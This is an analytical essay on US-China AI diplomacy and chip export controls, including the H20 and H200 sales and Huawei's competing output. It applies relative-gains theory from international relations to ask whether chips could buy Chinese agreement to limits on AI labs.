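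The Geneva talks therefore give some support to the view that China won't discuss safety without discussing chips. However, neither account describes a Chinese offer to accept limits if the controls were lifted. China also attended even though the US had made clear it was about to raise tariffs on Chinese goods. The US announced the new tariffs on the day of the talks, including a fourfold increase for electric cars.

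In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise is narrower than keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how the Los Angeles Times describes it. A government could keep the promise while using AI to warn of incoming missiles or recommend a response, as long as a person made the final decision. Bishop notes that the two presidents also affirmed the need for a prudent and responsible approach to the risks of military AI, but that is too vague to rule anything out.

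Washington doesn't appear to have traded chips for the Lima statement. Within weeks it extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory. Both presidents probably gave up little by making the promise, since neither is likely to have wanted a machine to start a nuclear war.

Official talks then lapsed. Sullivan says he urged Trump's incoming team to continue them, but it "didn't seem particularly interested". Interest returned in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model, which is very good at finding ways into computer systems, alarmed officials in both capitals. On this account, the change of administration ended the talks and alarm about Mythos revived them, and chips had little to do with either.

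### Beijing, May 2026

Trump and Xi agreed at their summit in Beijing that their governments would hold talks on AI. China's foreign ministry announced this a few days later, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit mentions neither AI nor chips. It lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and a Chinese promise to address American concerns about rare-earth shortages.

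DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* reports that in the months around the summit, the United States eased some of its controls, including those on the H200, while China suspended its export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals until November. So Washington was willing to relax chip controls as part of a wider truce, but at the time it needed minerals from China.

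### Washington, September 2026

The September summit produced the incident channel and a regular dialogue on AI, which American officials call the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both under one item and tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods under another, but none of the eight items mentions chips.

The two governments still have to write nearly all of the channel's rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then need to agree which incidents were serious enough to pass on, and would probably need to assign technical staff to the work. He thinks an AI agent breaking into a website in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution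 expects the governments to concentrate on cases of serious physical or economic harm. A break-in that harmed nobody might count under Triolo's test but not under Chan's, although it could be the best early warning of something worse.

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Sharing test methods could make a common testing rule easier to write later, but it doesn't require any lab to run tests or hold back a model that fails them.

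### Shenzhen, November 2026

The day after the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that this had "nothing to do with competition".

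The understanding goes further than the Lima statement, which promised human control only over the use of nuclear weapons. But according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, it was in none of the written statements released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how it would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer studies every target, or that he approves a hundred with one click.

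The Chinese account was vaguer. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). That account doesn't mention a separate agreement on military decisions.

Chips were in dispute, but there is no sign that they were part of the agreement. The new rule on data centres outside China took effect that same day, and Bessent said the H200 remained the best chip China could buy. Trump had put off tougher limits, according to US media reports cited by Head Topics, and told reporters, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there." Diplomacy therefore did affect the chip controls, but Trump was trying to keep a summit cordial rather than obtain limits on Chinese labs.

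The two presidents planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters, in a story carried by AsiaOne, expected them to discuss the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce there, and mentioned no pending AI agreement.

### What China has agreed to for nothing

Since 2024, Beijing has agreed to a promise on nuclear weapons, an incident channel, a regular dialogue and, by Bessent's account, a wider promise on military AI. It did so without any known concession on chips, and twice while Washington was tightening export controls. This is good evidence against the claim that China will agree to nothing on AI until those controls are eased.

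The agreements reached without payment are much weaker evidence about limits on the labs themselves, because none of them stops a lab in either country from training or releasing a model. Both governments could accept them without giving up much, which is probably why no payment was needed. The record doesn't show whether Beijing would accept a cap for nothing, or whether chips would persuade it, because Washington has not publicly offered that trade.

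Supporters of talks without linkage can reply that small agreements lead to larger ones. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for future cooperation. But progress has been slow. It took more than two years to get from Geneva to an incident channel without rules, and AI models improve a great deal in that time. Chan calls a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

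The two countries might also reach common limits without a treaty. Each could require safety tests at home and show the other its results, which would fit Thorbecke's idea of visibility. Similarly, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University says the talks should begin with how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. American tests would also meet Chinese state television's demand that Washington first prove its rules on its own companies. Washington could do this without exporting chips, but it would have to regulate American labs, and Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology.

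## Whether China wants the chips

Washington has never publicly offered Beijing chips in return for limits on AI labs. But twice in 2025, the second time in December, it agreed to let Nvidia sell China chips it had previously barred, in return for only a share of the revenue. Beijing's response is the closest available test of how much it values the chips. If it turns them down when they require no political concession, it is unlikely to accept limits on what its labs may train in exchange for them.

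### The H20 in 2025

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the export rules of October 2023. The chip calculates slowly but has fast memory, so it is better at inference than at training. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and Nvidia announced this six days later. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and supplies it no longer needed.

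The ban lasted about three months. In mid-July Nvidia said Washington had promised it licences, and in August Trump confirmed that the government would take 15% of the revenue in return. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that China would not get even Nvidia's third-best chip. He wanted to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology.

Chinese regulators soon moved against the H20. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors", hidden features that would let somebody track the chips or switch them off. Nvidia denied that the chips had any. In August Bloomberg News reported that the authorities were advising companies not to use the H20, especially for government work, and the Financial Times reported that some senior officials had found Lutnick's remark insulting. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s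 in the quarter that ended in October 2025. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that large orders had not come through because of geopolitics and growing Chinese competition.

Beijing gave up fairly little by turning down the H20, since Huawei's best chip already calculated much faster. The H200 was a harder test.

### The H200 from December 2025

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25%. The H200 calculates more than six times as fast as the H20. The formal rule followed in January, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Under the rule, Washington would judge each export application separately instead of refusing by default. Nvidia could ship China at most half as many chips as it shipped to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the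 United States had to test them. The US government would collect its 25% as a tariff on chips that passed through the United States on their way to China.

By May 2026 Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the retailer JD.com, to buy H200 chips. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that each could buy up to 75,000, or about 750,000 in total. None had shipped by the Beijing summit that month. In July a US trade official said very few had shipped, even counting Hong Kong, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking the chips.

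In July The Information, a technology publication, reported that Beijing had a much smaller number in mind. Chinese officials had told companies they could get permission to buy limited quantities for training, and total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000. Officials also wanted companies to prioritize Chinese chips for inference. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters story from November, repeats that account and adds that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 in the previous few months.

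Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, and then stopped. Kress, by then interim chief executive, told investors in November that there would be no more sales for the time being, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent.

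These figures are hard to reconcile. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, $2.4 billion buys 96,000 H200s, so most of the 600,000 in Hong Kong can't have been part of that quarter's sales. Nvidia may not have booked the rest as sales yet, or the two anonymous sources for the Hong Kong figure may have been wrong. By any of these figures, China imported far fewer H200s than Washington was willing to allow.

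Washington's conditions may explain some of the shortfall. Sending the chips through an American laboratory was unlikely to reassure Chinese regulators who already suspected backdoors. But the 25% tariff was probably not the obstacle, since it would not deter anyone willing to pay the prices on the unofficial market. By the end of October, CNA reports, unofficial sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier.

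### Self-reliance, before and after the controls

China was trying to replace foreign chips long before the United States restricted the sale of AI chips, as Phillips-Robins points out. In 2014 its government published a plan for the chip industry and set up a national investment fund, usually called the Big Fund, to pay for it. The fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, nearly $100 billion in total at the exchange rates of the time. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, set a target of making 70% of core components and materials at home within ten years.

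American sanctions then made the policy much more urgent. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred the telecoms company ZTE from buying American parts, and within weeks ZTE had stopped most of its business. Trump lifted the ban that summer, partly as a favour to Xi. The US blacklisted Huawei in 2019 and cut it off from TSMC's factories in 2020.

In the proposals it adopted in October 2025 for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, the Communist Party called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in key technologies, and it listed integrated circuits first.

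The government also pushes companies to buy Chinese chips:

- Companies must seek approval to import even the Nvidia chips that Washington allows, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*.
- In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to take out any foreign ones.
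- Some local governments have cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that run on Chinese chips, according to the Financial Times. The discount matters because Chinese chips use more power for the same work.
- The day after Trump's H200 announcement, the Financial Times reported that the Ministry of State Security was considering asking buyers to explain why Huawei's products wouldn't do.

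Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, concedes that its chips are less powerful than imported ones but says that their supply is guaranteed, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, a Russian summary of an article in The Register. Xu has a commercial interest in saying so, but the H20's history supports his case for accepting weaker chips. A lab that planned its data centre around H20s in March 2025 would have lost its supplier in April and got it back in July, before Chinese regulators intervened.

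### Domestic output against demand

The research firm IDC counted 2.008 million AI accelerators (chips for training and running models) shipped in China in the first half of 2026. According to The Standard's breakdown, Nvidia shipped 678,000 (34%), down 44% from a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000 (28%), up from just over 300,000. Four smaller Chinese suppliers, led by Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, together shipped another 19%.

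The two companies' own bosses describe the market differently. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, said the controls had cut its share of China's data-centre chip market to effectively zero, while Xu says Huawei already outsells Nvidia there. IDC did not say which Nvidia products it counted or whether they included smuggled ones, which may explain part of the difference. Huang was also lobbying against the controls, so it suited him to make Nvidia's losses look total.

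Chip counts overstate how much computing power Chinese suppliers provide, because their chips are weaker than American ones. Phillips-Robins cites public estimates that, adjusted for performance, American firms would produce at least 20 times as many chips as Chinese firms in 2025 and at least 50 times as many in 2026. The 2026 figure was a forecast, since he was writing at the end of 2025. Huawei has nearly doubled its shipments since then, but even a doubling would close little of a gap that large.

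Xu admits that Huawei can't make enough chips for its Chinese customers. It is hard to say how far short it falls, but orders for the RTX PRO 5500, a fairly modest Nvidia card for powerful desktop computers, give an idea. The card is weaker than the H200 and complies with the export rules. By October 2026 customers in China had ordered more than 6 million of them, three times the number of AI accelerators shipped there in the first half of the year. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent alone had ordered over 3 million, worth more than $35 billion, mainly for inference, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*.

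Real demand is surely lower than that, because Nvidia had told partners they might receive only 5 to 10% of what they asked for, and buyers who expect rationing tend to ask for more than they need. Still, a tenth of those orders would be about as many chips as Huawei shipped in six months.

Huawei announced in September 2025 that its next chips would use high-bandwidth memory of its own design, and it now plans to release one version of its Ascend 960 in early 2027 and another in the third quarter of that year, ServerNews reports. It had not expected to match the H200 until late 2027, but may do so a little sooner if the new schedule holds. Once it does, an American offer of H200s will be worth much less. Chinese factories would still have to make the new chips in large numbers without the best foreign machines.

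### What the labs want

Chinese lab leaders have been open about their shortage of compute. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been the company's problem, but the embargo on high-end chips was. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said OpenAI could put enormous amounts of compute into next-generation research, while his own team used most of its compute just meeting customers' needs. He gave Chinese companies at most a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years.

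Tencent's managers indicated in November 2026 that the chip shortage hurts training more than inference. Tencent's cloud business mainly runs inference, and James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, said that a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips could now run its more efficient models. But Martin Lau, the president, said that the new American rule on overseas data centres "sets everyone back in China" and expected it to slow the training of Tencent's next model, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*.

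Tencent's capital spending that quarter was 81.4 billion yuan, almost as much as in the first half of the year. A company that can spend that much has little use for cash grants from an international fund, but it does need someone to sell it better chips.

Labs that couldn't import the best chips rented them abroad. ServerNews' *Tencent* (2026) reports that Tencent did so through Datasection, a Japanese company, and under a deal with Oracle that has since collapsed. Other labs may have bought the chips through subsidiaries outside China, a possibility that worried American officials, according to Stanciuc's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (2026). CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) gives an estimate that rented overseas chips could make up about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027.

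The models themselves may contain some evidence of this. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, which suggest their developers trained them on Blackwells. A Blackwell presumably leaves the same pattern in Malaysia as in Shanghai, so the study can't show whether the chips were rented or smuggled.

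The November rule made renting much harder. Besides requiring licences for shipments to South-East Asia, it sets new requirements for overseas data centres that provide "significant volumes of computing power" to Chinese companies, according to *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China* (Hindustan Times). By early December Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic suppliers, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (AsiaOne, 2026). They did this because the rule threatened their supply, so it is poor evidence that they now prefer Huawei. Alibaba's interests are mixed, though, since its subsidiary T-Head competes with Nvidia.

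The labs and the state would therefore judge a trade of chips for safety differently. The labs would have to live with the limits, but they would also get the chips, and some might consider that a good bargain. The state would have to let an American company take orders away from Huawei, and it would depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off. Washington would be negotiating with the state, so the labs' demand for compute would help only if they could persuade their own government, and they have had little success with that. Alibaba and Tencent were reportedly pressing for H200s in December 2025, and eleven months later the better-supplied companies had about 10,000 each.

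### Has Beijing lost interest, or is it holding out?

One explanation for the refusals is that Beijing has given up on American chips. It has discouraged imports of the H20 and held up the H200, which was better than anything China could make. In September 2025, according to the Financial Times, it also told companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. If so, a licence for American chips would win few or no concessions from Beijing, however much the labs wanted the chips.

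The other explanation is that Beijing is turning down older chips while it waits for something better. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington they wanted the controls on high-bandwidth memory eased as part of a trade deal. It also reported that Vice Premier He Lifeng's negotiators had raised the subject in several rounds of talks. The report came out in the same month as the advice not to buy H20s, so Beijing was asking for a component that Huawei needed while discouraging purchases of a finished chip that competed with Huawei's.

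A Chinese negotiator could also reasonably conclude that holding out leads to a better offer. Beijing turned away the H20 in the summer of 2025, and by December Washington was offering the H200, though Huang's lobbying may have had more to do with that than anything Beijing did.

It seems more likely that Beijing is rationing foreign chips than that it has lost interest in them or is merely waiting for better ones. It lets them in for work that Chinese chips can't yet do well, and keeps the rest of the market for Chinese suppliers. If it had lost all interest, it would not have let companies import tens of thousands of H200s, and if it were merely waiting for better chips, it had no obvious reason to tell companies to save those H200s for training. If Beijing is rationing, it would probably accept some Blackwells for training but ration those too, and it would be more eager for memory or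 machines, which would help Huawei sell more.

This is a guess about motives, and most of the evidence for it comes from anonymous sources. Chinese officials would also want to look uninterested if they were bargaining. Their public complaints about the controls don't prove that they want the chips, because a government can object to a ban on principle without wanting to buy the goods. In November 2026 they warned Washington against further curbs on chip exports, while hundreds of thousands of chips that Washington had approved sat in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission.

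### Blackwells in two or three years

In November 2026, Trump suggested that the US might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years and called the chips Washington had allowed so far "sort of semi-obsolete", according to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*.

By late 2028, China may not need Blackwell chips. Huawei plans to release its Ascend 970 that year with 288 gigabytes of memory that can deliver 14.4 terabytes a second. Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, has the same amount of memory but delivers about 8 terabytes a second. Memory is only one part of a chip's performance, and Huawei could miss its date or make too few chips. But if Huawei came close to its plan, Blackwells would compete with a Chinese chip, and Beijing has so far restricted imports that compete with Chinese chips.

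It's also doubtful whether Trump could deliver. His term ends in January 2029, so a sale in three years would be up to his successor. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill from Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren, would stop Nvidia from selling Blackwells to China for at least 18 months. It had reached the final negotiations over the annual defence bill when Trump spoke. In early December he said that two forthcoming Nvidia chips would surpass Blackwell and that China should not get access to the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says Two Forthcoming Nvidia Chips Will Surpass Blackwell* (2026).

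An unconditional offer of Blackwells or memory would show fairly quickly whether Beijing had been holding out. Washington has made neither.

### Machines and know-how

The Multilateral Fund helped China build its own industry to make the gases that replaced CFCs, and Chinese chemical companies became the world's largest producers of them.

American officials wanted chip sales to do nearly the opposite. Phillips-Robins explains that the Trump administration hoped Nvidia would draw customers away from Chinese chipmakers, depriving those firms of the revenue and experience they need to improve. The equivalent for the Fund would have been shipping American refrigerators to China to put Chinese factories out of business. Beijing was unlikely to see this as a favour, let alone as payment for a concession.

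A closer parallel would be to sell China lithography machines, license the methods for making high-bandwidth memory, or train engineers to run chip factories. There is good evidence that Beijing would want at least the machines. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's revenue in 2024 because Chinese factories were buying as many as they could of the older machines ASML was still allowed to sell them, and Beijing has not told the factories to leave those machines unused.

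China is also working on replacements for foreign chipmaking machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Beijing was requiring chipmakers to use Chinese equipment for at least half of any new capacity. Earlier that month, Reuters described a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine in Shenzhen that could generate the light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. An offer of foreign machines would therefore lose value over time, though probably more slowly than an offer of chips.

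It is also the offer Washington is least likely to make. The machines would help China make military chips and take away much of Washington's hold over China's chip supply. Know-how is worse in this respect, because nobody can take back what an engineer has learned. Even people who would tolerate some chip sales want to be stricter about machines. Phillips-Robins wants tougher limits on equipment to accompany any H200 sales. He suggests starting with a proposal from the House China committee to end all sales of immersion lithography machines, the older type that ASML is still allowed to sell to some Chinese companies. Washington also spent years persuading the Dutch and the Japanese to give up such sales, and would now have to explain to them why it had reversed its position.

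Finished memory chips might be a compromise. Chinese negotiators have asked for them, they would help Huawei instead of competing with it, and the South Korean suppliers could stop deliveries if China broke its promises. But every shipment would also help Huawei replace Nvidia, and the Trump administration approved Nvidia's sales to China partly to hold Huawei back.

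## Whether payment would strengthen a rival

The payments China would probably want most, high-bandwidth memory and lithography machines, would also help its chip industry most. An American official could therefore believe that a trade would make both countries safer and still oppose it, because China might gain more than the United States. Political scientists call this a concern for relative gains. It hardly arose with the Multilateral Fund, because the foam machines the Fund paid for were of no use to China's military.

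### Grieco's formula

The idea comes from realism, a school of international relations that starts from the fact that no world government protects states from one another. In 1979 the realist Kenneth Waltz wrote that insecure states considering a deal have to ask "Who will gain more?" and not just whether both will gain. If one state gains twice as much as the other, he argued, it may use the difference to damage or destroy its rival.

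Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, took up Waltz's point against scholars who thought international institutions could make cooperation much easier. In his formula, a state's satisfaction with a deal, U, is

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k measures how much the state minds its rival gaining more. He assumes that k is above zero even between allies and rises with fear. He compares it to a number in Lewis Richardson's model of arms races, which measures how strongly one state believes it must match another's new weapons. Grieco doesn't claim that every state wants to get ahead of the others, only that every state is afraid of falling behind.

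To apply this to chips, suppose limits on AI are worth 10 to each country, selling chips earns the United States 1, and the chips are worth 6 to China. The United States gains 11 and China gains 16, a difference of 5. Washington's satisfaction is 11 − 5k, so it accepts the deal only if k is below 2.2.

Now suppose China gets the same number of chips, but the limits also keep it from using them for the most dangerous work, such as training a model that can break into foreign computer systems. That might reduce the chips' value to China from 6 to 2. China then gains 12, the difference shrinks to 1, and Washington accepts the deal at any k below 11.

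Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, prefers a weighted average of a state's own gain and the difference between that gain and its rival's, which makes these thresholds easier to interpret. Washington would accept the first deal if it put at least 31% of the weight on its own gain, and the second if it put just over 8% on it.

The second deal depends on China obeying the limits. If it cheated, it would get the full value of the chips, and the United States would lose some or all of the 10 it expected from the limits. Even if China complied, it could use the chips to run many copies of models it already had, including for its army.

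### Two rivals or many

Snidal (1991) agrees in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that relative gains can prevent a deal between two states, but argues that they matter much less when more states are involved. A state with several rivals may fall behind the one it makes a deal with while keeping up with the rest.

If the United States had five equally worrying rivals and sold chips only to China, China would gain 16 as before, and the other four would gain 10 each because safer AI protects them too. The average rival's gain would be 11.2, barely above the American gain of 11, so Washington would accept the deal at any k below 55.

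The United States doesn't have five equal rivals in AI. If it put 90% of the weight on China and the remaining 10% on everyone else, the average would be 15.4 and the limit on k would be 2.5, only slightly above the original 2.2. Snidal's argument therefore offers little reassurance here, and he says that relative gains may still affect cooperation when a few states dominate.

Other scholars doubt that the argument holds even when there are many states. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, contends that it rests on two inaccurate assumptions. In an earlier exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco accused Snidal of assuming away the realist case, and Snidal replied with a further proof of his result. This dispute about many states matters little for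 AI because there are two leading powers.

Snidal also finds, more usefully for AI, that relative gains matter much less if the deal wasn't a prisoner's dilemma to begin with, where each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. A training cap probably is one, because a lab that secretly exceeded it could get ahead. An incident channel mostly isn't, because a government that wants to prove an attack was an accident gains little by keeping quiet about it. Fear of the other side's gain is therefore a weaker reason to refuse a channel.

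### Can the gains become force?

A rival's larger gain is dangerous only if the rival can use it against the other side. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, models states that first divide the gains from cooperation and may then fight. The state that gained more can attack if the losses from fighting would be small enough, which gives the other reason to refuse the deal. If the losses would be too large, the extra gain poses no such threat and both can accept. The states start out indifferent to relative gains and come to care about them when force is a realistic option.

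Nuclear weapons would make a war between the United States and China ruinous for both, which by Powell's reasoning should lower k. A few hundred thousand more chips wouldn't change that. But AI might make some kinds of attack possible with little loss to the attacker. Hacking a power grid takes far fewer resources than invading a country, and the victim may not know whom to blame. Some people also fear that a much more capable AI could help one side find the other's missile submarines, which would weaken nuclear deterrence.

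*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's blog post, explains why such an advantage would matter so much. The usual argument for cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma assumes that the players will meet again and can punish whoever cheated. If one player can eliminate the other, there may be no next round. It is very uncertain whether AI could ever give a country such an advantage, but an official who thinks it could will set k much higher than one who expects AI to be an ordinary industry.

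Gains can also be useful without a war. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models two states whose weapons affect how they settle other disputes, even if neither attacks. China could similarly use stronger AI to get its way over Taiwan or trade. Grieco found Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other important reasons for states to worry about relative gains.

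Lieshout gives one reason why k might change during a deal. He argues that states mind a rival's gains more as the power gap between them narrows, because even a small gain can then become a threat. If Washington paid China in yearly batches of chips, each batch would narrow the gap and make the next one harder to approve. Payments to a country far behind would be much easier to approve.

### How much would chip sales narrow the gap?

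Lieshout also criticises Grieco for leaving out what happens without a deal. A state may make an alliance from which its partner gains far more if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. In the example, the 10 that each side gains from limits already includes the benefit of avoiding any shared danger, but the objection also applies to the chips. Suppose Huawei would soon provide 4 of the 6 that China would gain from imported chips. Refusing the deal would then leave China 4 ahead and give Washington a satisfaction of −4k. Accepting would give it 11 − 5k, which is higher at any k below 11. Washington's choice therefore depends partly on how much the imports would add to what China would otherwise have.

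In December 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that China would buy more than 2 million H200-class chips over the next year if the United States didn't restrict sales. Phillips-Robins, citing this estimate, says the purchases would cut the American lead in installed AI compute from over ten times to between 1.2 and 5 times. If the lead started at exactly ten times, a fall to five would mean that China imported as much compute as it already has, and a fall to 1.2 would mean that it imported more than seven times as much. The range is presumably so wide because outsiders don't know how much compute China has or how many chips it would buy.

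By the same arithmetic, 200,000 chips would leave the United States with roughly six to nine times as much compute as China. Imports have stayed far below 2 million chips, which is consistent with 80,000 Hours' later estimate of a roughly 16-fold lead.

Phillips-Robins thinks the number of chips China can buy matters far more than which type. Labs need many chips to train models, run them for customers and try out new methods, and in 2024 OpenAI used most of its compute for research. A lab with more chips can also build better products, and the extra revenue makes it easier to buy more chips. The benefit of a payment in chips could therefore grow after delivery.

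He also points out that some licensed chips would replace ones that Chinese companies already smuggle or rent abroad. If sales stayed in the low hundreds of thousands, many of the licensed chips might add nothing to China's compute. He wrote that in 2025, before the November 2026 rule made renting harder. A licensed chip now probably adds more, which also makes it a better payment.

The effect of the extra compute on Chinese models is harder to predict. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found that Chinese models trailed the best American models by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The 80,000 Hours figure of six and a half months is close to that average.

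This is a surprisingly small gap for countries so unequal in compute. If the size of the largest training runs slightly more than triples each year, as Belfield expects, a 16-fold lead equals about 2.4 years of growth. Chinese labs make up some of the difference by learning from American models, and American companies don't use all their chips for training.

At the same rate, doubling a lab's compute equals about seven months of growth, or roughly the whole present gap. The 200,000 chips would equal between one and six months. These are rough upper limits, because a lab that has been following others can't keep advancing by copying once it has caught up. The estimates suggest that a few hundred thousand chips could noticeably shorten the American lead but probably not end it, while millions might end it.

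### Commercial AI and the Chinese army

China's government expects civilian technology to serve its armed forces, a policy it calls military-civil fusion. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) argues that selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China would strengthen its army. It reports that the army has put DeepSeek's models into its hospitals and displayed "robotic wolves" in an amphibious landing exercise in October 2025. It also says parts from Nvidia, Intel and other American firms have helped China's military AI programme grow.

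FDD is a think tank that opposes the sales, and its examples don't show that more H200s would make much difference. One is a hospital assistant, which isn't a threat. Another is a walking robot, which has to run on chips it can carry rather than on H200s in a data centre.

Reuters found closer links to the military in October 2025, when it reviewed hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records. The state arms manufacturer Norinco had presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek to carry out combat-support operations autonomously. Researchers at a university in Xi'an said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. These documents show what the army is interested in and what suppliers want to sell it, but they don't prove that the systems work in combat.

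Jensen Huang told CNN in July 2025 that China's army wouldn't rely on American chips because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. His argument is plausible for weapons that must work during a war with the United States, but less persuasive for research. The same Reuters review found patents from military-linked institutions that mentioned Nvidia's A100.

Washington can't do much to keep licensed chips from the Chinese military by choosing who may buy them. Phillips-Robins expects the US government to struggle to stop buyers from passing chips to others inside China. But refusing to sell doesn't leave the military short of chips either, because it needs fewer than the internet companies do and Beijing can supply it first. If Beijing does, a shortage mainly affects companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

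Most of the military risk from a payment therefore probably comes from the models that commercial labs could train with the extra compute. If Alibaba built a model that was very good at finding weaknesses in computer systems, the army could use it without owning any H200s. A limit on training such models would address that risk more directly than a promise to sell only to civilians.

### The argument for keeping China dependent

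If Nvidia took revenue and experience away from Huawei, as the Trump administration hoped, chip sales could help the United States relative to China. Chinese engineers would also keep writing programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software, and would find it expensive to switch.

There is some evidence that working with demanding customers helps chipmakers improve. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia's for training after persistent technical problems, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. A chipmaker learns a lot from such failures, but only if labs keep trying its chips.

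In the example, suppose imports are worth 6 to China, but it loses 3 because they set Huawei back. China then gains 13 in total, only 2 more than the United States, and Washington accepts at any k below 5.5. But the chips are now worth only 3 to China, and the more they set Huawei back, the less China will give up to get them.

The larger difficulty is that Huawei can't make enough chips for the customers it already has. If ByteDance buys 50,000 H200s, Huawei can sell other customers the chips ByteDance would have bought. Imports would hurt Huawei mainly once it could make enough chips to need more customers, and by then Beijing could protect it by refusing permits for foreign chips.

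At the $25,000 per chip assumed earlier, 2 million H200s would bring in $50 billion, of which the US government would take $12.5 billion. This would be a real gain for the United States, and Nvidia could spend some of its share on designing better chips. But Nvidia already leads in chips, and the sale would give China the resource it is shortest of.

### Beijing's fear of a frozen ranking

China can also object on grounds of relative gains, because a freeze at today's levels would lock in American superiority. Suppose the safety gained from limits is worth 10 to each country, but China loses a chance to catch up that it values at 13. The limits are then worth −3 to China and 10 to the United States.

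Paying China 3 would cover its loss, much as the Multilateral Fund covered incremental costs, but the United States would still gain far more. Suppose Washington instead sends chips worth 6 and earns 1 from the sale. China then gains 3 and the United States gains 11. If k is the weight Beijing puts on that gap of 8, its satisfaction is 3 − 8k, and it refuses unless k is below about 0.4. Beijing could therefore refuse chips worth twice its loss.

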